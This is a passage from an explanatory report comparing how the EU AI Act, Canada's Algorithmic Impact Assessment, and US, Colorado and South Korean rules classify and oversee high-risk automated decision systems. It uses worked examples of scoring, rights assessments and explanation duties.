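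A single limit would also suit some uses badly, because a system used to detain people calls for different measures from one used to offer them help. A company that knows how a system will be used could choose a more suitable measure than a committee, but the provider often knows less about the use than its customer does.

A standard should probably require every provider to report false positives, false negatives and precision for each group, at the thresholds its customers are likely to use, but leave lawmakers, courts and accountable public bodies to decide which differences are acceptable for bail or benefits. Discrimination law already settles some of these questions, and following a standard under the AI Act does not protect a company from a discrimination claim.

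### Documents, logs and instructions

The Act deals with opacity mainly by requiring information for people who build, buy or inspect AI systems. The most detailed information is in the provider's technical documentation, which covers the design, the main assumptions, what the system optimises, the training data and the test results. Regulators can demand this documentation and the data sets and, under stricter conditions, the source code. Neither the customer nor the person being scored has a general right to see the documentation.

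Under Article 13, the deployer receives instructions for use, which must state the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known risks, and explain how to interpret its output. They must also include the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Leaving these figures out would be hard to justify for a system that ranks people, but a provider could use the phrase to argue that they aren't required.

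The system must also record events automatically, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. For remote biometric identification, such as a police search for an unknown face, the log must show when the search took place, which database the system searched, which picture produced a match and who verified it. Such a record could help a lawyer in a case like Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida.

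Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months may be too short for someone who notices a pattern only after many rejections. Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and the parties were still disputing evidence in 2026.

### What the human overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

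Recruiters could not edit a score or change the ranking in the recruitment tool that the Swedish researchers Brännström and colleagues examined. Under Article 14, they would at least need a practical way to set a score aside. Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes, though a deployer could do this by adding a few known errors to the outputs they review. The Digital Omnibus made clear that the separate duty to support staff's knowledge of AI does not require employers to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

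Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The second check may catch few of the first person's mistakes, because the same resemblance would mislead both. Suppose each officer wrongly accepts an innocent lookalike 60 per cent of the time. Both would accept him 36 per cent of the time if their mistakes were independent, but the true figure is probably closer to 60.

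### Who must assess the effect on people's rights

A provider cannot know how every customer will use its system, so Article 27 requires some deployers to do a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using it. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper from a Spanish consumer federation, lists those covered: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to assess insurance risks. The insurance category covers life and health insurance. A municipality that uses an AI tool to rank CVs has to do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool does not.

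The deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people it could affect
- the specific harms they could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

It must update this information when something changes. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, explain that the assessment concerns a specific use, not a technology in general. In their example, the same AI video surveillance system may be proportionate in a high-crime area and inappropriate where there is no such public interest.

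Deployers carry out the assessment themselves and send the results to the national regulator. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, presents a draft questionnaire for the assessment and invites comments until 15 January 2027. The Commission is also looking for deployers to test the questionnaire on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which will be available as an online tool.

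A questionnaire helps because many organisations do not know how to do this work. In interviews, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that many people working with high-risk systems cannot systematically assess or reduce these risks. But ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) warns against turning the assessment into a simple checklist. Article 27 also does not forbid a deployer from using a system after finding a serious risk, although other laws may.

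The Digital Omnibus lets deployers refer to relevant parts of a data protection assessment they have already done. This avoids duplicate work but could carry over the earlier assessment's neglect of other rights. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that, according to a note from the Commission's research department, data protection assessments pay limited attention to those rights in practice.

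### Rating each right separately

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for rating the risks. Mantelero wrote the note for researchers who apply for EU funding. It is separate from the draft questionnaire and is not official EU guidance, but it shows how a deployer could do the assessment.

The method rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. Likelihood depends on how probable the harm is and how many of the people concerned it could reach. Severity depends on how grave the harm is and how much effort it would take to overcome. The assessor combines the two into an overall rating for that right, chooses measures to reduce the risk, and rates it again.

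Suppose a city wants to score welfare applications for fraud and would stop payments during an investigation. The ratings in this table are invented.

| Right | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to reverse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | High | Medium | Very high | High | Very high |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium | High | High | High |
| Data protection | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

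The city then decides to keep paying people while it investigates them. The model will wrongly flag just as many applicants, but they can still pay their rent. Gravity for the right to social assistance might fall to medium and the effort to reverse the harm to low, which could bring the overall rating down to medium. The rating for non-discrimination stays high if the model still flags foreign applicants more often, so the city has to correct that too or stop using the model.

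The method does not average the ratings. Mantelero and colleagues explain in the 2025 guide that a small effect on data protection cannot make up for a large effect on freedom of expression. In the example, numbering the levels from 1 to 4 would give an average of (4 + 3 + 1)/3 ≈ 2.7 before the city changed its plan, which hides the very high risk to people's income. If the city added three more rights with low ratings, the average would drop to about 1.8, although the original risks would be the same.

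The ratings are still judgements, so two offices could rate the same system differently. The Catalan data protection authority released free software for a closely related method in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, quotes its warning that the results "depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization". For example, a city could rate the risk of discrimination as low because it has never compared error rates between groups.

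### What the affected person can find out

Farah, the bookkeeper in the earlier example, applies to a private company that uses a high-risk AI system to rank CVs. The company must tell her that it uses the system. If it rejects her because of the ranking, and the decision seriously affects her in a way she considers harmful to her rights, Article 86 entitles her to a clear and meaningful explanation from the company. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

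This right can apply even when a recruiter made the final decision, whereas the GDPR rules applied in SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet concern decisions based solely on automated processing. Farah might learn from the explanation that the tool ranked her 25th, that the recruiter read only the first 20 CVs, and that she lost points for not knowing the company's accounting software. She could dispute a factual error, but she would not learn whether the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men.

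The company may not know either, because it has the provider's instructions but no general right to the full test results. Article 86 still puts the duty to explain on the company, not the provider.

The table shows who can see each kind of information under the Act.

| Information | Deployer | Regulator | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and full test results | No general right | On request | No |
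| Instructions for use | Yes | Yes | In a public EU database, except for police and migration systems |
| Logs | Those under its control | On request | No |
| Rights impact assessment, if required | Writes it | Receives the results | At most a published summary, if a public authority carried it out |
| Explanation of a decision | Writes it | Can check it | On request, if Article 86 applies |

Data protection law may let Farah obtain the data the company holds about her, including her own score. The Act gives her no access to other applicants' results, so she cannot test the tool for bias herself. She can complain to the regulator, which can examine the documentation and test data. However, the regulator has to protect trade secrets and does not have to show her what it finds.

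## Canada's scored questionnaire and other national schemes

The EU's AI Act classifies a system mainly by checking its purpose against a list. Canadian federal departments instead answer a questionnaire about how they will use a system, and their total score determines which of four impact levels it gets. The same model can therefore get a higher level for refusing benefit claims than for sorting benefit files. But officials score their own projects, and the point values depend on judgements about harm that are hard to verify.

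### Which systems need an assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments but not private companies, because the Secretariat sets administrative policy for the federal government. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it starts using an automated system for decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests.

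The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgement, including rules that officials write by hand. It would cover a program that applied the Dutch rule on missing signatures, though the AI Act probably would not.

Canada's directive also has no exemption for preparatory work. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope if it supports a decision at any point, even when an officer makes the final one. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Claim Summary Tool*, for example, highlights key details in applications for disability benefits, which employees then review before deciding. The tool therefore seems to be in scope, whereas the European Commission would exempt a similar one if officials also had to read the original reports. Canada's broader scope is manageable because a minor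 tool can get a low impact level, which brings few duties.

### From answers to a level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The examples below follow the wording in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Area | Example of what departments must answer | Questions | Maximum points |
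|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Does the programme serve disadvantaged groups? | 10 | 22 |
| System | Who developed and configured it? | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Is it secret or hard to explain? | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | Does it concern benefits, immigration or policing? | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | How severe, lasting and reversible are the effects? | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Could biases in the training data lead to discrimination? | 16 | 55 |
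| Total | | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, meaning steps that reduce the risk. These steps include consulting outsiders, keeping an audit trail and giving people a way to challenge decisions. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it can take 15 per cent off its risk score. Otherwise it gets no reduction. The final score as a percentage of 169 determines the level: up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

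Suppose a project has 95 risk points and 61 mitigation points. It has 79 per cent of the mitigation points, so its score stays at 95, or 56 per cent, which is Level III. With one more mitigation point, it would pass the 80 per cent mark. The score would drop to

0.85 × 95 = 80.75,

or 48 per cent, which is Level II. A single extra safeguard, perhaps a minor one, could therefore free the department from having a human make the final decision.

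Adding the areas together can also hide a severe harm. A system that scored the maximum for decision and impact but nothing in the other areas would get 60 points, or 36 per cent, and fall in Level II. One that scored the maximum for data, system and algorithm but nothing for impact would get 87 points, or 51 per cent, and fall in Level III. Real projects won't be this extreme, and some of the data questions are relevant to harm because they concern bias and accuracy. Still, Mantelero's method for the AI Act avoids this problem by rating each right separately.

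The instructions also reward departments for not knowing the answer to a question, because they must then choose the option with the lowest score. Some questions, including the one about bias in the training data, offer "unsure" as an answer. For the others, finding out more can only raise the score.

### What each level requires

The table shows the main differences between levels in the 2023 version of the directive.

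| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Explanation to each person refused | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
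| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Approval | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Departments can also meet the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends consulting people from affected groups where possible.

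According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable and strengthened testing and monitoring. The type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

Some duties apply at every level. Departments must test for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results and tell people how they can challenge a decision. When a department buys a system from a company, the government must keep the right to inspect and test it, and to let outside experts do so in an audit or a court case. If a Canadian department used a product like COMPAS, the government could examine the formula even if it were a trade secret.

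### An insurance model that sorts old claims

Canada's employment insurance pays benefits to people who lose their jobs. Officers may have to recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about a claim. About 300,000 of these tasks arise each year, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model for reducing the backlog of these tasks.

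The model predicts whether recalculating an ended or inactive claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it the same. The department can then close the files with no predicted change and give the others to officers. Staff check a random sample of the no-change files, and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it.

The assessment put the model in Level I with 30 points. Of these, 18 came from answers about data, such as the use of personal information and links to other computer systems. Questions about the seriousness, duration and reversibility of the effects added only seven, because the department chose the mildest option for each. The model received 29 mitigation points, too few to reduce its score.

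The mild answers are open to doubt. The department reported that the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90 per cent of the time. If this means that 10 per cent of the files it labels "no change" do need one, closing 100,000 such files would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. Some would have been overpaid and others underpaid. The department considered these effects brief and reversible, but an underpaid person may never learn of the mistake, and spot checks would catch only some of these cases.

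The department also described the automation as partial, meaning that the model supports an officer. That description fits files that officers go on to examine better than it fits files closed on the model's prediction without an officer checking them.

### The same model refusing claims

The second column below shows a hypothetical case in which the department uses the same model and data to refuse new claims automatically. It uses invented values because the published document lists points only for the answers the department chose. It assumes that questions with four options are worth 1 to 4 points, that full automation is worth 4, and that each "yes" is worth 3.

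| Question | Sorting old files | Refusing new claims |
|---|---|---|
| How automated is the decision? | Partly: 2 | Fully: 4 |
| Does it require judgement? | No: 0 | Yes: 3 |
| Are the stakes very high? | No: 0 | Yes: 3 |
| Is there intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | No: 0 | Yes: 3 |
| Can the effects be reversed? | Yes: 1 | With difficulty: 3 |
| How long do they last? | Briefly: 1 | Months: 2 |
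| Effect on rights and freedoms | Little or none: 1 | High: 3 |
| Effect on equality, dignity and privacy | Little or none: 1 | High: 3 |
| Effect on health and well-being | Little or none: 1 | Moderate: 2 |
| Effect on economic interests | Little or none: 1 | Very high: 4 |
| All other answers | 22 | 22 |
| Total | 30 | 52 |

In 2024 the maximum risk score in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* was 126. If the insurance assessment used that maximum, sorting files scored 24 per cent, near the top of Level I. Refusing claims would score 41 per cent, which is Level II. The department would then have to get a peer review, publish a notice and explain each refusal to the claimant.

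But the system would not need a human to make the decision. Even with the most severe answer to all six questions about the effects on claimants, it would total 59 points, or 47 per cent, and stay in Level II. This is because the 22 points for other answers do not change with the use, and neither do the many points the department never scored in areas such as secrecy. Different point values or the newer version of the questionnaire could change the result. In the newer version, the project, decision and impact areas account for 82 of the 169 points, so what a department does with a system still affects only about half of the scale.

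The example also shows that one answer can change a project's level when its score is near a boundary. The department answered "no" when asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable, although many of them had recently lost their jobs. If a "yes" was worth 3 points, it would have raised the published score to 33, or 26 per cent, and put the model in Level II. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* rated another project meant to clear a backlog, an assistant for handling federal pay cases, at Level II.

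### Who checks the answers?

Departments have to explain many of their answers in writing, which should make it harder to pick low scores without good reason. In the insurance assessment, though, the department answered six questions with the same two sentences about reducing the backlog, which did not mention claimants who were owed money. Three of those questions were about why the effects would be brief and reversible, why people's rights would be little affected, and why their equality and dignity would be little affected.

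One assessment does not show how well departments comply in general. But the problem is probably not limited to this one, because people the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted during an earlier review of the directive also asked for better assessments and stronger oversight.

The Secretariat oversees compliance and can ask for evidence, but the directive requires peer review only from Level II upwards. A department that underestimates its risks may be placed in Level I and avoid the review that could have revealed the mistake. Requiring outside checks of a random sample of Level I assessments would close this gap with little extra work for most departments.

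Newer questions, which were not in the insurance assessment, address some of the weaknesses. Departments must now say whether they have checked for proxies for protected characteristics, whether they have compared the system's performance across groups, and how much harm it could do by wrongly including or overlooking someone.

World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that the criteria, requirements and scoring have changed over time. This is sensible for a new tool, but it means that scores from different versions can't be compared directly. Departments must also update an assessment when a system's functions or scope change. If the insurance department went from using its system to sort files to using it to refuse claims, it would have to answer the questions again.

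Publication is perhaps the best safeguard in the Canadian scheme, because anyone can read the insurance department's answers and disagree with them. Under the AI Act, a provider that decides its system is not on the list publishes nothing.

### Triggers in the United States and South Korea

Other governments use a legal test instead of points, and the tests differ in how much influence a system must have on a decision.

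US federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to introduce minimum safeguards for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment and a way to appeal. A model like the Canadian one would probably not count as high-impact if an American agency used it only to choose which file an officer opened first, but it might if its prediction closed the file. The Canadian directive covers both uses.

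Colorado's 2024 AI law mainly targeted private companies. As first passed, it applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. A factor can be substantial without being the main one, so this test is easier to meet than the federal one. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026, which gave them another session to rewrite it.

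Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, a system is "high-impact" if it is used in a listed field, such as hiring, loan screening or public services, and could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Companies can ask the science ministry whether their system qualifies. The government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

Words such as "principal" and "substantial" are open to dispute. An agency can say that its officers consider many things besides the score, just as SCHUFA said that its customers made the decisions. To settle the matter, someone has to find out how often officers depart from the score.

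### Why the weights are hard to justify

Researchers have proposed more elaborate scores. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, combine the likelihood and severity of a fault with five ratings of its setting. Likelihood (L) and severity (I) each go up to 5, and a formula converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25).

The total score is then

0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R,

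where C stands for the social sensitivity of the use, G for how strictly the law regulates it, T for technical exposure, E for how widely the system is available, and R for the risk that remains after safeguards.

U is 0.95 for discriminatory results when L and I are both 5. With the suggested ratings for a general-purpose chatbot, the total is 0.77, which counts as high risk. The ratings for a recruitment system raise it to 0.86, or critical, and those for an internal research model lower it to 0.69, or moderate. This order is reasonable, but the setting adds points instead of multiplying the risk. As a result, a fault with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.44 in a chatbot and would score 0.53, or moderate, in a recruitment system.

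Multiplying by a context factor would keep that score at zero, but someone would still have to choose the factor. A factor of 3 for hiring and 1 for chatbots would imply that the same error is exactly three times as bad in hiring as in a chatbot. The weights in Mekky and colleagues' fairness tests present the same problem.

The choice of weights can decide which problem an organisation tackles first. Suppose a chatbot has a common and fairly severe fault (L = 5, I = 4), and a recruitment system has a rare but very severe one (L = 1, I = 5). With the standard weights, the chatbot scores 0.76 and the recruitment system 0.69. If 0.20 of the weight moves from U to C, the order reverses, with the chatbot at 0.71 and the recruitment system at 0.77. Accident records cannot show which order is right, because the weights reflect how much people care about different harms as well as how often those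 harms happen.

The likelihood ratings are also weak, because they are based on how often each fault appears among more than 1,200 cases in a public database of AI incidents. These counts can't show how likely a fault is, since nobody knows how many times people used the systems without a problem. Opaque systems may also produce fewer reports, because their victims do not know what happened. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that incidents go unreported and that the severity ratings still depend heavily on expert judgement.

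They also ran simulations that varied the ratings slightly. The score for discriminatory results in a chatbot had a standard deviation of only 0.011. This understates the uncertainty because the simulations kept the weights fixed, and the weights are one of its largest sources.

A system scores higher on regulation (G) if the AI Act classes it as high-risk. A high total therefore partly reflects the law's classification and can't serve as independent evidence that the classification is right.

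### Points or a list

A points system can account for facts that a list misses. For the hospital score, a questionnaire could ask how many patients would go without care, how long the effect would last and whether anyone would notice, instead of whether the hospital is public or private. It could also give a lower score to a city that sends letters about unclaimed benefits than to one that stops people's benefits.

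Canada can use a questionnaire because the department that fills it in also decides how to use the system, so it knows the relevant facts. A company that sells recruitment software to thousands of employers cannot answer the questions for all of them. It can more easily check whether its product ranks applicants, and it can do this before making a sale. The Canadian method would therefore work better for deployers than for providers, and in the EU it might be most useful in the rights assessments that some deployers already have to do.

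Both approaches can be gamed. A company may rename a ranking tool to keep it off a list, and a department may change "high" to "moderate" in a few answers until the level drops. The second is perhaps harder to prove, because each answer can be defensible even if they all favour a lower level. Canadian assessments show the points beside each answer, which helps outsiders check the arithmetic but also shows officials which answers to change to lower the score.

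A list gives less freedom to the person filling in the form, and it does not imply that a system scoring 26 per cent is measurably riskier than one scoring 25. It is also easier for an affected person to use. A claimant can understand a rule that a human must decide every refusal, but would struggle to show that a department should have given its system 87 points instead of 84.

Governments could use a short list to set a minimum level and points to add further duties. Canada could, for example, put every system that refuses benefits in at least Level III, however simple its data. A department could then earn points for good record-keeping, but a human would still have to make the decision.
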